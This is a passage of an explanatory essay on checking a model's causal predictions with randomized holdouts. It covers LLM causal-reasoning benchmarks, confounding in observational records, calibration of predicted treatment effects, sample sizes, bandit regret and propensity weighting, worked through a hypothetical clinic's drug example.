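When the records can't answer a question, a useful adviser would propose a way to answer it. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability using 744 published studies of real policies. Models were given the background of each policy and asked to design a study of its effect, including the method, variables and assumptions. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 and chose the right method 49.3% of the time. Models were not asked to predict the policy's effect, and their designs were scored against the published ones, so a different but defensible design may lose points. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, and it was the least accurate of the six models in Vivalt's study.

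*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a benchmark in which they run the experiments themselves. It simulates production systems, such as greenhouses and data centers, whose output has dropped. A model has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls to change. The benchmark assigns the causal role of each control at random, so general knowledge about greenhouses doesn't help. To pass, a model has to recommend a fix that recovers at least 90% of the best possible improvement and explain the cause.

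GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the simulated systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, while some models passed in none. When only the fix is counted, Astra succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 51% for a simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them. When the models had tried a fix that worked, they recommended it 95% of the time. They did less well at choosing which experiments to run, and every model did badly on systems with two separate causes.

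A second part of the benchmark states the causal question and lets the model collect data to answer it. On the basic questions, nine of 17 models scored at least 96% in at least one setup. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost never repaired a system in the first part. A model may therefore answer a well-posed causal question correctly and still be poor at working out what to test.

ACED measures a different ability from Vivalt's study. The models in Vivalt's study could use what they had read about similar programs, whereas ACED is designed to make such knowledge useless. A language model's causal advice is probably most reliable when many published experiments have tested similar decisions, and least reliable when the effect depends on facts specific to one organization.

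### Why a good forecasting record is not enough

AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that one came third in a recent round of the Metaculus Cup, a competition with about fifty questions on topics such as who will win an election. FutureSearch offers its forecaster's track record as a reason to trust its decision forecasts. Such a record is some evidence, since knowing what causes an event often helps to predict it. But most of these questions involve no choice between actions, so a forecaster can do well on them without estimating the effect of any decision.

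Questions conditional on an action do not solve this, because the usual scoring rewards the observational answer. The question about a pause can be scored only if a pause passes, and then it will have passed for the usual reasons. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), where lower is better. With the invented numbers above, disaster follows 62% of the pauses that pass. A forecaster who answers 62% would score 0.24 on average, and one who gives the correct causal answer of 7% would score 0.54. Training or selecting forecasters on such questions would therefore favor the answer that misleads the legislator. Bets conditional on a decision have the same problem.

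Even a test about policy changes may not measure their effects. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked models whether activity on the Chinese social network Weibo rose or fell after five changes to its fact-checking rules. They note that their records are observational and do not show that the new rules caused activity to rise or fall.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compares how accurately language models predict people's answers with how accurately they predict the effects of interventions. It uses a randomized study of 11 interventions meant to influence people's views and behavior on climate change, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small, older language models simulated each participant's answers. They were nearly as accurate about individual answers as simple statistical models,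 with an average error of about 25 points on a 100-point scale against 23. But their errors about the effects of the interventions were twice as large as the statistical models', at about 9 points against 4. Across countries, the correlation between errors about individual answers and errors about effects was only 0.10.

Li and Ji also tried choosing a prompt the way a user without experimental data would have to, by checking which one best reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention. For all three models, the best match came from a prompt that included answers from similar people. That prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which asked the models to reason from people's values and beliefs,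 made the estimates more accurate in eight of the nine combinations. Li and Ji could tell that this prompt was better only because the original study had assigned the interventions at random.

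## How a randomized holdout tests a prediction

To run a randomized holdout in the drug example, the clinic would choose the treatment for one patient in twenty by coin toss. Comparing the model's predictions with what happened to those patients is simple, but some ways of setting up or scoring the test reintroduce the original error.

### The procedure

1. **Fix the eligible cases and the permitted actions.** The clinic writes down which patients can enter the draw and which treatments the draw can assign. It might leave out patients for whom a doctor considers either option unsafe. Each action needs a definition that staff can carry out, such as a specific dose. The results will apply only to the kinds of patients who can enter.
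2. **Record a prediction for every action.** Before the draw, the model predicts the patient's risk of relapse both with the drug and without it, and the clinic stores both numbers. A model that already knew the assigned treatment might take it as a sign of how ill the patient is. It also helps if the doctor writes down which treatment they would have chosen.
3. **Draw.** One draw decides whether chance will settle the case, and another picks the treatment. Neither can depend on anything known about the patient. Alternating between treatments is not good enough, because staff who know what comes next could hold a severe patient back until it is the drug's turn.
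4. **Carry out the assigned action.** If doctors override the draw for their sickest patients, severity influences the treatment again. Some overrides may be necessary for safety. The clinic should record them and still count the patient under the treatment that was drawn.
5. **Log the draw.** The log has to include whether chance settled the case, which action it picked, and the propensity of each action, which is one half for a fair coin. Without this, nobody can later separate the randomized cases from the ordinary ones, or weight them if the odds were unequal.
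6. **Measure the outcome in the same way in every case.** If randomized patients get extra check-ups, doctors will find more of their relapses, and the two groups will differ for a reason unrelated to the treatment.
7. **Score the predictions** by a rule chosen before the outcomes are known.

*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order for successive automated decisions. The system receives the case, makes a prediction for each action, chooses an action at random with known probabilities, and then observes the outcome.

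The reason the procedure works fits on one line. Write Yᵃ for the outcome that would follow action a. Then

P(Y|A=a, X, randomized) = P(Yᵃ|A=a, X, randomized) = P(Yᵃ|X) = P(Y|do(a),X)

The first equality holds because a patient who gets action a shows the outcome Yᵃ. The second holds because the draw is independent of the patient's potential outcomes. The second equality fails in the clinic's ordinary cases because the patients who get the drug are sicker than the rest.

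### Comparing randomized cases with ordinary ones

With enough patients, the clinic would see this:

| | Model's prediction | Relapse in ordinary cases | Relapse in randomized cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 37% | 37% | 25% |
| No drug | 24% | 24% | 40% |

The ordinary cases rule out another explanation, that the illness has changed since the model was trained. If it had, the model would probably be wrong about both groups. But it is exactly right about the ordinary cases, so its error on the randomized cases must have something to do with how the doctors choose treatments.

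A model that gave the correct causal answers, 25% and 40%, would look wrong by 12 points for patients on the drug and 16 points for the others when tested on ordinary cases. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) shows this in a simulation. The researchers built a correct model of what would happen if people were never treated, then checked it against the people who happened to go untreated. In that check, the model wrongly appeared miscalibrated and no better than assigning everyone the average risk. An organization that tests only on ordinary cases may therefore reject a model that would have helped it.

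A model can also do worse on randomized cases when no relevant variable is hidden. Suppose the doctors had recorded severity, and the model predicted a 25% relapse rate for mild patients on the drug, when the true rate is 10%, because its training data included so few of them. Only a tenth of ordinary patients on the drug are mild, so the model's average prediction for the drug is 38.5%, close to the actual 37%. Half of the randomized patients on the drug are mild, so the average prediction is 32.5%, while the actual rate is 25%. The error grows from 1.5 points to 7.5 because randomization increases the share of mild patients on the drug, the group with the least training data.

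The way to distinguish this from hidden confounding is to compare cases that have the same record and received the same action. If m(a,X) is the model's prediction, its error about the effect of imposing a is

m(a,X) − P(Y|do(a),X) = [m(a,X) − P(Y|a,X)] + [P(Y|a,X) − P(Y|do(a),X)]

The left-hand bracket is the model's error about ordinary cases of this kind, and the right-hand bracket is the bias from confounding. Mild patients on the drug relapse 10% of the time whether a doctor or the coin chose their treatment, so there is no confounding, and the model's 15-point error about them is a failure to learn from the records. In the original example, the records omit severity, and patients with identical records relapse at 37% when doctors chose the drug and 25% when the coin did, so all 12 points of the model's error come from confounding. More ordinary data would help in the first example but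 not the second. If the ordinary cases include no mild patients on the drug, the comparison is impossible, and the model extrapolated its prediction for them from other patients.

Differences in the mix of cases can bias a comparison much more than hidden factors do. Heckman, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Selection Bias Using Experimental Data*, lecture slides based on a 1998 article, separate the two in data from a US job-training program. They compared 508 men whom a random draw had kept out of the program with 388 eligible men who had not taken part. Neither group received the training, so it cannot explain any difference in their earnings. The men kept out by the draw earned $342 a month less on average, and differences in the mix of men more than accounted for this gap. Some kinds of men appeared in only one group, which narrowed the gap by $218, and the kinds that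 appeared in both did so in different proportions, which widened it by $584. Hidden differences among comparable men narrowed it by $23.

The remaining bias among the comparable men was estimated at $38 a month, almost as much as the $44 by which the training raised earnings. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $63, so the true bias may have been zero. When Heckman and his co-authors compared men from different cities, the average bias remaining after matching was about $216 a month in size, nearly five times the effect of the training. This is a good reason to draw both groups from the same place and period.

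In *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008) randomly split 445 students into two groups. One group was randomly assigned to a short course in either mathematics or vocabulary, while the other chose between the two courses. Everything else was the same for both groups, including the classes and the tests. The mathematics course raised mathematics scores by 4.01 points out of 18 among students assigned at random, but appeared to raise them by 5.01 among those who chose.

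The students had also answered a long list of questions beforehand, such as how much they liked mathematics. Adjusting for their answers with ordinary regression removed 84% of the bias in the mathematics result and 94% in the vocabulary result. Another standard method, using only sex, age, marital status and ethnicity, removed 17% and 30%. The evidence that the two groups differed at all was borderline, so these percentages are rough, but they still suggest that a holdout can also help find what the record is missing. If the clinic starts recording severity and the gap between ordinary and randomized cases closes, severity was the confounder or a good stand-in for it.

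Medical studies sometimes come close to this design. *Comparing the Performance of Statistical Adjustment Methods By Recovering the Experimental Benchmark* (2020) uses a British study in which 357 patients were randomly assigned to surgery or medicine for reflux, and 453 others at the same 21 hospitals chose between them. But the study did not randomly decide who could choose, so the patients who chose may have differed from the others from the start. A holdout prevents such systematic differences by using a random draw to decide which cases go into each group.

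With enough cases, a test for any difference will detect confounding that is too weak to matter. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) instead tests whether confounding exceeds a given strength, defined by how much the hidden factor changes the odds of treatment. At the clinic, the odds of getting the drug are 1 to 1 for a patient of unknown severity, 9 to 1 for a severe patient and 1 to 9 for a mild one, so the strength is 9. The method can establish only a minimum strength, because a factor with less influence on treatment and more on relapse could produce the same difference. If it used only the average effect at the clinic, that minimum would be about 2.4, even with unlimited data.

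### Why pooling the records fails

It is tempting to add the randomized cases to all the others and analyze everything together. With a small holdout this changes very little. If a patient's propensity for the drug is a in ordinary cases, and a fair coin settles a share e of all cases, the propensity overall is

(1 − e)a + e/2

At e = 5%, it falls from 90% to 88% for severe patients and rises from 10% to 12% for mild ones. Half the patients still get the drug, and 88% of those are severe. The pooled records therefore show

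P(relapse|drug) = 0.88 × 40% + 0.12 × 10% = 36.4%

P(relapse|no drug) = 0.12 × 60% + 0.88 × 20% = 24.8%

The drug still appears to raise the risk, by 11.6 points instead of 13. If the clinic makes a share e of its decisions at random, the apparent increase is 13 − 28e points, so the sign stays wrong until e exceeds 46%.

Weighting could correct the pooled records if the clinic knew each patient's true propensity. Counting each severe patient on the drug 1/0.88 times and each mild one 1/0.12 times would restore equal numbers of both. But those propensities depend on severity, which the clinic did not record. It knows only that half of all patients get the drug, so it would count everyone twice, which would not correct the imbalance. The clinic knows the propensity for certain only in the randomized cases, so it has to analyze them separately. Where software makes the ordinary decisions and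 logs its probabilities, analysts can weight those cases and use them too.

Training a model on pooled data runs into the same difficulty. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a system in which 1% of the data are randomized. If the model trains on everything, the other 99% bias its estimates, and if it trains on the 1% alone, it has too few examples. Giving the randomized data extra weight is a compromise that solves neither problem. Using the two kinds of data for different purposes worked better at Google. At an online newspaper that recommends stories, for example, a model would use the ordinary data to learn how interesting each story is and the randomized data to learn how much a prominent position adds to a story's readership. Randomized cases used for training can't also be used for testing, so an organization that wants to do both has to divide them.

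### Scoring the predictions

Nobody can check a drug's predicted effect on an individual patient, because a patient who took the drug and stayed well might have stayed well without it. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026) points out that, for this reason, the usual check in machine learning, comparing each prediction with the correct answer, does not work for effects.

Randomization makes it possible to check averages instead. Xu and Yadlowsky (2022), in *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, give each case a number that is usually far from its own effect but correct on average. If π is the probability of assigning the drug, the number is Y/π for a patient who got it and −Y/(1 − π) for one who did not. With a fair coin, and Y = 1 for a relapse, a patient on the drug who relapses counts as 2, a patient without it who relapses counts as −2, and everyone else counts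 as 0. At the clinic these numbers average

½ × 2 × 0.25 − ½ × 2 × 0.40 = −0.15

which is the true effect, a reduction of 15 points. An analyst can take the same average within any group of patients defined before the draw.

Even the share of patients whom the drug helps remains unknown. Relapse rates of 25% with the drug and 40% without it would result if the drug prevented relapse in 15% of patients and harmed nobody, but also if it prevented relapse in 40% and caused it in 25%. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) describes two simulators that no randomized trial could tell apart, because they predict the same results for each treatment and the same average effect. One predicts that 87% of people benefit, and the other predicts that 61% benefit and 39% are harmed.

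The simplest score is the error in the average effect. The clinic's model predicts that the drug raises relapse by 13 points, but the drug actually lowers it by 15, so the error is 28 points. It also helps to report the error for each action, as Laudy recommends, because errors in the two predictions can cancel. A model that predicted 35% with the drug and 50% without it would get the effect right even though both risks were 10 points too high. That error wouldn't affect a doctor's choice of treatment, but it would mislead a patient who wants to know the chance of a relapse.

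A model can also predict the average effect correctly but be wrong about different kinds of patients. The drug reduces relapse by 20 points in severe patients and 10 in mild ones. Suppose the clinic now records severity, and a new model predicts reductions of 30 points and zero. The average is still right, but doctors who relied on the model would withhold the drug from mild patients who would benefit from it. Checking the calibration of the predicted effects would reveal this error. A model is calibrated if, among the cases for which it predicts an effect of δ, the average effect is δ. Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call this moderate calibration in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*. They contrast it with strong calibration, which requires the predictions to be right on average in every subgroup defined by a combination of the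 model's inputs.

Analysts can group the randomized cases by predicted effect and compare the predicted and measured effects in each group. The new model is off by 10 points in both groups. Analysts can also fit a line to the measured effects against the predicted ones, as Vivalt did with the language models' forecasts. Here the measured effects differ by 10 points where the model predicted a difference of 30, so the slope is one third instead of 1, a sign that the model exaggerates the differences between patients. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) applies this kind of test to a field experiment with borrowers, using only those whose payment plan the experimenters imposed, not those who could choose one. The researchers trained a model on a random part of this group and tested its predicted effects on the rest.

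Grouping has two drawbacks. The measured effect in each group varies by chance, so averaging the squared gaps makes even a perfect model look miscalibrated. Xu and Yadlowsky remove most of this bias by replacing each square with a product, in which one factor comes from a single patient and the other from the remaining patients in the group. The result can also depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups. Sadatsafavi and colleagues avoid boundaries by ordering patients by predicted effect and keeping a running total of the difference between the predicted and measured effects. The total fluctuates around zero if the model is calibrated and drifts away from zero if it isn't. In simulated trials with 500 or 5,000 patients, their tests wrongly rejected calibrated models about 5% of the time, as intended.

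Calibration alone does not make a model useful. One that predicts a 15-point reduction for everybody is perfectly calibrated and gives no help in deciding who needs the drug most. A proper score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. "Proper" means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probability, and the Brier score has this property. On randomized cases, the true probability is the interventional one. These are the expected Brier scores at the clinic, where lower is better:

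| Prediction (drug, no drug) | Ordinary cases | Randomized cases |
|---|---|---|
| 37%, 24% | 0.208 | 0.234 |
| 25%, 40% | 0.228 | 0.214 |

The misleading model scores 0.02 better on the ordinary cases and 0.02 worse on the randomized ones. If the clinic randomized 5% of cases and scored all of them together, the misleading model would score 0.018 better overall.

A model can also score well overall while making large errors about actions that the decision policy rarely takes. Qiao and colleagues studied a common method that adjusts its predicted ranges until they contain the outcome in 90% of recorded decisions. In a simulation where the rarest action could have a propensity as low as one in 1,000, the ranges for the worst-predicted action would have contained the outcome in only about 42% of all cases. Weighting the recorded errors by propensity removed much of this gap in the simulations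 where the choice of action biased the records.

### What the draw should decide

In the drug example, the random draw could assign either the drug or no drug. Many organizations prefer a one-sided holdout, which only withholds actions that would otherwise have been taken. The newspaper could randomly leave out some of the stories it was about to recommend and compare their readership with that of the stories it did recommend. Muralidharan and colleagues explain that this measures the effect of recommending the kinds of stories the system already recommends. If the system never recommends reports on the local chamber of commerce, this holdout can't be used to find out whether a prominent position adds few readers to them.

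The drug example shows how much the choice of design can matter:

| Patients | Relapse with the drug | Relapse without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors would prescribe it | 37% | 56% | −19 points |
| Doctors would not | 13% | 24% | −11 points |
| Everyone | 25% | 40% | −15 points |

A one-sided holdout that withholds the drug from some of the patients due to get it measures only the top row. The clinic can use that row to decide whether to keep prescribing as it does now, but whether to extend the drug to more patients depends on the row below. Randomly assigning patients from both rows to either treatment can fill in the whole table, if doctors write down their own choice beforehand.

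The table also splits the misleading 13-point difference in the ordinary records into two parts:

37 − 24 = (37 − 56) + (56 − 24) = −19 + 32 = 13

The drug lowers the relapse rate by 19 points among the patients who get it, but without it their rate would be 32 points higher than that of the patients who don't get it. Heckman and colleagues measured this second kind of difference in the job-training data.

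To measure how a recommendation affects stories it would never normally recommend, the newspaper has to recommend some of them. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that the results would be realistic, because readers who see a dull story at the top of the list may ignore the rest. The newspaper could instead add random noise to the scores its system uses to rank stories. This mostly changes close calls, where more data is usually most valuable. But it also changes many recommendations at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. Muralidharan and colleagues often randomized decisions directly because the results were easier to interpret, then checked them against a more realistic method and found that the two agreed well.

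Sometimes an organization can recommend an action but not impose it. Suppose doctors can prescribe the drug only when a computer recommends it, which it does for a random half of patients. Doctors accept the recommendation for 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. In the recommended half, 30.5% of patients relapse, compared with 40% in the other half. Comparing patients by the treatment they received would reintroduce the confounding. Within the recommended half, 37% of those who took the drug relapse and 24% of those who didn't, the same rates as in the ordinary records.

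The difference of 9.5 points between the halves is the effect of making the recommendation. Of the patients who received a recommendation, 50% took the drug. The rest would have gone without it either way, so they contribute nothing to the difference. Dividing 9.5 by 0.5 gives a reduction of 19 points among the patients who took the drug, the same figure as in the one-sided holdout. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) extends this reasoning to experiments with several options, in which people who decline an assigned option get the one they said they preferred. People who would decline get their preferred option whichever one they are assigned, so the comparison measures the effect only for people who accept an alternative to their favorite.

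The division is valid only if the recommendation affects relapse only through the drug. It would be invalid if, for example, doctors also watched the recommended patients more closely. This assumption is harder to defend when nobody randomized the encouragement. Zhang and Heng (2020), in *Bridging preference-based instrumental variable studies and cluster-randomized encouragement experiments*, treat the preferences of hospitals and physicians as a kind of encouragement, since patients are more likely to get a treatment that their hospital favors. They use statistical matching to make such data resemble a randomized experiment, but hospitals that favor a treatment may still differ from others in the rest of their care.

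When an AI system only gives advice, the simplest solution is to define the action as giving the advice. The model then predicts what percentage of patients will relapse if the computer recommends the drug. The correct answer is 30.5%, and the holdout tests the prediction without any division. This answer depends on how often doctors follow the advice, so it will change if they come to trust the system more.

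### What a pass and a failure establish

A small holdout will often show no significant difference between the predictions and the results because it has too few cases to detect one, so the lack of a significant difference should not count as a pass. Xu and Yadlowsky argue that the organization should first decide how large an error it can tolerate, and pass the model only if the data make a larger error unlikely. Suppose the clinic can tolerate an error of 5 points in the average effect. The model passes if the plausible range for the error is −3 to 4 points, and fails if it is 8 to 20. If the range is −12 to 14, the clinic needs more cases.

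Passing the test shows that the model's predictions are, on average, close enough to the interventional probabilities for the eligible patients and the actions in the draw. If the clinic tested calibration, passing also shows this within each group it compared. The model can pass without having learned why the drug works, and it may still be wrong about smaller groups or treatments the draw never assigned. Muralidharan and colleagues advise against basing decisions on predictions that no draw could test, such as what an iPhone user would do on an Android phone.

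A pass on this test remains valid if the doctors start prescribing differently, which is not true of accuracy on ordinary records. A model with the correct interventional probabilities stays correct as long as the drug, the patients and the patients' other care stay the same.

If the predictions fail the test, they are wrong about what would happen if the clinic imposed a treatment. The failure doesn't show why they are wrong, which is why the comparison with ordinary cases matters. Before concluding anything about the model, the clinic should also check that staff followed the random assignment and measured relapse the same way for everyone.

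The model that failed may still be useful for planning, such as estimating how many hospital beds the clinic will need if its doctors keep prescribing as they do now. The failure also doesn't mean that the doctors choose badly, since fewer of their patients relapse than would if nobody got the drug.

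## How much to randomize, and what it costs

The size of a holdout depends mainly on how large an error it has to detect. In the drug example, the model's prediction of the drug's effect was wrong by 28 points. A few dozen patients are enough to detect an error that large, but detecting an error of 3 points takes thousands.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the clinic will accept a 5% chance of rejecting a model whose predicted effect is right. If the prediction is wrong by an amount d, the clinic wants an 80% chance of detecting it, which statisticians call 80% power. The standard formula for the number of patients in each randomized group is

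n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / d²

where p₁ and p₀ are the relapse rates with and without the drug. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square bracket measures how much outcomes vary by chance, and here it equals 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.4275.

For the 28-point error, n is about 43, or 86 patients across both arms. If the clinic randomizes 5% of its decisions, it needs 1,720 decisions to collect them. For a 3-point error, n is about 3,720, which takes about 149,000 decisions at the same rate. A clinic with 1,000 patients a year would finish the first test in under two years and the second in about 150 years.

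Approving a good model also takes many cases. If the clinic tolerates an error of up to 5 points, even a model with no error needs about 1,800 patients per group, or 72,000 decisions, for an 80% chance of passing. Recording severity and comparing patients of similar severity would reduce all these numbers by about 15%, because severity explains some of the variation in outcomes.

### When the test repays its cost

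Under the doctors' usual practice, 30.5% of patients relapse. When a coin flip determines who gets the drug, 32.5% do, so the test causes an average of 2 extra relapses per 100 randomized patients. Among severe patients, randomizing raises the relapse rate from 42% to 50%, because half of them go without a drug that most would have received. Among mild patients, it lowers the rate from 19% to 15%.

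Giving the drug to everyone would reduce the relapse rate to 25%, preventing 5.5 relapses per 100 patients compared with current practice. The 86-patient test would cause 1.7 extra relapses, so if it led the clinic to treat everyone, the relapses prevented would offset these after 32 more patients.

However, 86 patients are too few to justify that decision. The estimated effect would have a margin of error of about 20 points, so a typical result of a 15-point reduction would rule out the model's prediction but not the possibility that the drug does nothing. Even proof that the drug helps on average would not be enough, since the doctors might be right to withhold it from some patients.

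The clinic can settle this by comparing the relapse rate of patients whom the coin assigned to the drug, 25%, with that of ordinary patients, 30.5%. This takes about 1,000 randomized patients and causes 20 extra relapses. Treating everyone would prevent as many over the next 364 patients. The clinic needs far fewer randomized patients if doctors write down their own choice before the draw. Treating everyone changes nothing for patients who would get the drug anyway, so the clinic can then look only at those who would not, whose relapse rate is 13% with the drug and 24% without it.

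| What the clinic wants to find out | Randomized patients | Decisions at a 5% share | Extra relapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is wrong, if its error is 28 points | 86 | 1,720 | 2 |
| Whether treating everyone beats current practice, with doctors' choices recorded | 310 | 6,200 | 6 |
| The same, without doctors' choices | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Whether a correct model is within 5 points | 3,590 | 72,000 | 72 |
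| Whether a model is wrong, if its error is 3 points | 7,440 | 149,000 | 149 |

The test in the last row would not be worth running here. A model that predicted a reduction of 12 points instead of 15 would lead to the same treatment, so the 149 relapses would bring no benefit. More precision is justified only if it could change a decision.

The number of extra relapses depends on how many patients the clinic randomizes. Randomizing a smaller share mostly makes the test take longer, and the delay can lead to more relapses than the randomizing does. At a 5% share, the clinic treats 19,000 other patients as usual while it collects its 1,000 randomized patients, and giving all 19,000 the drug would have prevented about 1,045 relapses. At a 20% share, the test would end after about 5,500 decisions. Randomizing would then cause 22 extra relapses instead of 20, but the number caused by the delay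 would fall to about 240.

A small share still makes sense sometimes. If relapses take a year to appear, a clinic that randomizes a large share may randomize far more patients than it needs before it sees any results. The loss from waiting also disappears if current practice turns out to be best, though the clinic can't know that beforehand. The best size is different for a holdout meant to supply training data for updating a risk score.

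### Regret and bandits

Researchers have studied the payoff lost to experimenting most thoroughly in bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In these problems, someone repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the action chosen. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to William Thompson's 1933 paper on choosing treatments in clinical trials.

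Regret is the total payoff lost by not always taking the best action. If action a pays Δₐ less on average than the best action, and the method chooses it Tₐ times, the expected regret is

R = Σₐ Δₐ × E[Tₐ]

Suppose a bandit method at the clinic decides whether each patient gets the drug, without knowing which cases are severe. Each patient who goes without the drug adds 0.15 expected relapses to the regret.

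The simplest method is epsilon-greedy, which picks an action at random in a fixed share ε of cases and otherwise picks the one with the best results so far. An organization that acts on its best evidence but keeps a permanent 5% holdout is using this method. Once the drug looks better, 2.5% of the clinic's patients still go without it, which leads to 3.75 extra relapses per 1,000 decisions, or about 559 over 149,000 decisions. Regret grows in proportion to time because the rate of experimentation stays the same long after the answer is clear.

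One remedy is to reduce the share over time. If the share falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of decisions so far, regret can grow only logarithmically. But Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain that this schedule requires a good lower estimate of the gap between the best action and the next best, and that performance degrades quickly without one. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a slower schedule that doesn't require knowing the gap. With two actions, it still randomizes about 5% of cases at the 149,000th decision. Its regret grows roughly as t^(2/3), which is faster than logarithmic but slower than linear. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) kept the share fixed in its experiments, citing an earlier study that found no practical advantage in reducing it.

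Other methods base the amount of experimentation on the results so far. Confidence-bound methods choose the action that would be best if each were as good as the data plausibly allow. One version adds a bonus of √(α ln t / 2Tₐ) to each action's average payoff, where t is the number of decisions so far, Tₐ is the number of times the action has been chosen, and α is an adjustable setting. If α = 2 and, after 1,000 decisions, 75% of the 900 patients given the drug have stayed well, compared with 60% of the 100 not given it, the bonus is 9 percentage points for the drug and 26 for no drug. The totals are 84 and 86, so the next patient goes without the drug, because too few patients have gone without it to rule out that no drug is better.

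Thompson's method, now called Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each action, draws one rate at random from each range, and takes the action with the highest draw. An action that looks worse is still chosen sometimes, but less often as evidence accumulates.

Regret grows with the logarithm of time for both kinds of method, and it can't grow more slowly for any method that does well on every such problem. In the long run, such a method has to try an inferior action about ln n / kl times in n decisions, where kl measures how easy it is to tell the two success rates apart. For rates of 60% and 75%, kl is 0.054. Over 149,000 decisions, about 220 patients would go without the drug, leading to 33 extra relapses instead of 559.

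Existing records can reduce the cost further, if they are sound. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision*, consider a company that has to place an advertisement below either a video or an image for 10,000 users. The image position gets more clicks from every type of user, but the company's records suggest the opposite, because users who like videos click more and saw more advertisements below videos. These are the expected regrets:

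| Strategy | Clicks lost |
|---|---|
| Trust the raw averages in the records | 225.6 |
| Randomize the first 4,000 users, then use the winner | 60.1 |
| Adjust the records for users' preferences | 52.3 |
| Adjust the records, then continue with a bandit | 5.6 |

The last two strategies work because the records include the confounder. The clinic's records omit it, so a bandit that started from them would begin with a false estimate that the drug is harmful. Bareinboim and colleagues present a method, robust to hidden confounding, for using records in a bandit. The clinic's records would contribute little, because the ranges of relapse rates consistent with them, with and without the drug, overlap too much to favor either option.

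### Why low regret starves the test

The 220 untreated patients would be enough to show that the drug works, but too few to measure its effect precisely. Their relapse rate would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Detecting a 3-point error in the model would take about 2,090 untreated patients, even with an unlimited number on the drug. If the number of untreated patients grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, the clinic would reach 2,090 after about 10⁴⁹ decisions.

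This is a particular problem for testing predictions, because some errors are never corrected. If a model is too pessimistic about an action and the organization rarely tries it as a result, there may be too few cases to show that the model was wrong.

Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, treat low regret and precise estimates as competing goals. They call a design Pareto optimal if improving it on one goal would make it worse on the other, and they construct a method that can be set to different balances. An estimate's error falls with the square root of the number of cases, while the total loss from trying the inferior action rises in proportion to that number, so halving the error means four times the loss.

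*Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) extends the idea to choices of several actions at once, such as a set of features shown together on a video platform. The method picks a random combination at decision t with probability 1/(2t^α), where α ranges from 0 to ½. Half of all decisions stay random indefinitely if α is 0, but only about 390 of the first 149,000 would be random if α is ½.

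How much to randomize depends on how the organization will use the results. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) gives the example of hospitals in a pandemic, which may accept worse outcomes for a while to learn how well treatments work. Testing a model's predictions is similar, since the results will affect every later decision based on those predictions.

### Weighting cases by their probability

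The sample sizes above assume a fair coin. If the odds differ between kinds of cases, a plain average gives too much weight to the kinds where the action was likely. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by estimating P(Y|do(a)) as

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[Aᵢ = a] Yᵢ / pᵢ

where pᵢ is the logged propensity of action a in case i, and 1[Aᵢ = a] is 1 if the case received that action and 0 if not. A patient who had a 1 in 20 chance of going without the drug, did so and relapsed counts as 20 relapses. On average, this makes up for the 19 in 20 similar patients who got the drug.

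Large weights make the estimate noisy. If the true rate is μ and every case has propensity p, each term in the sum has variance μ/p − μ². For the 40% relapse rate without the drug, 10,000 decisions give these standard errors:

| Propensity of no drug | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 points |
| 5% | 2.8 points |
| 1% | 6.3 points |
| 0.1% | 20 points |

The doubly robust estimator reduces the noise by starting from a prediction for every case, m(a,X), and using the weighted outcomes only to correct it:

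(1/n) Σᵢ { m(a,Xᵢ) + 1[Aᵢ = a] (Yᵢ − m(a,Xᵢ)) / pᵢ }

Even a bad prediction can reduce the variance of the estimate. The clinic's model predicts 24% without the drug, and the true rate is 40%, so the correction adds 16 points on average. At a propensity of 5%, using this prediction lowers the variance per case from 7.84 to 5.29. A correct prediction would lower it to 4.8.

"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right. If both are wrong, their errors multiply. Suppose the logged propensity is 10% but the real one was 8%. Plain weighting would then estimate the relapse rate at 32%, while the doubly robust estimator, using the model's prediction of 24%, would estimate it at 36.8%. Neither method would correct the estimates for the clinic's ordinary cases, because severity wasn't recorded and so both the predictions and the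 propensities would be wrong.

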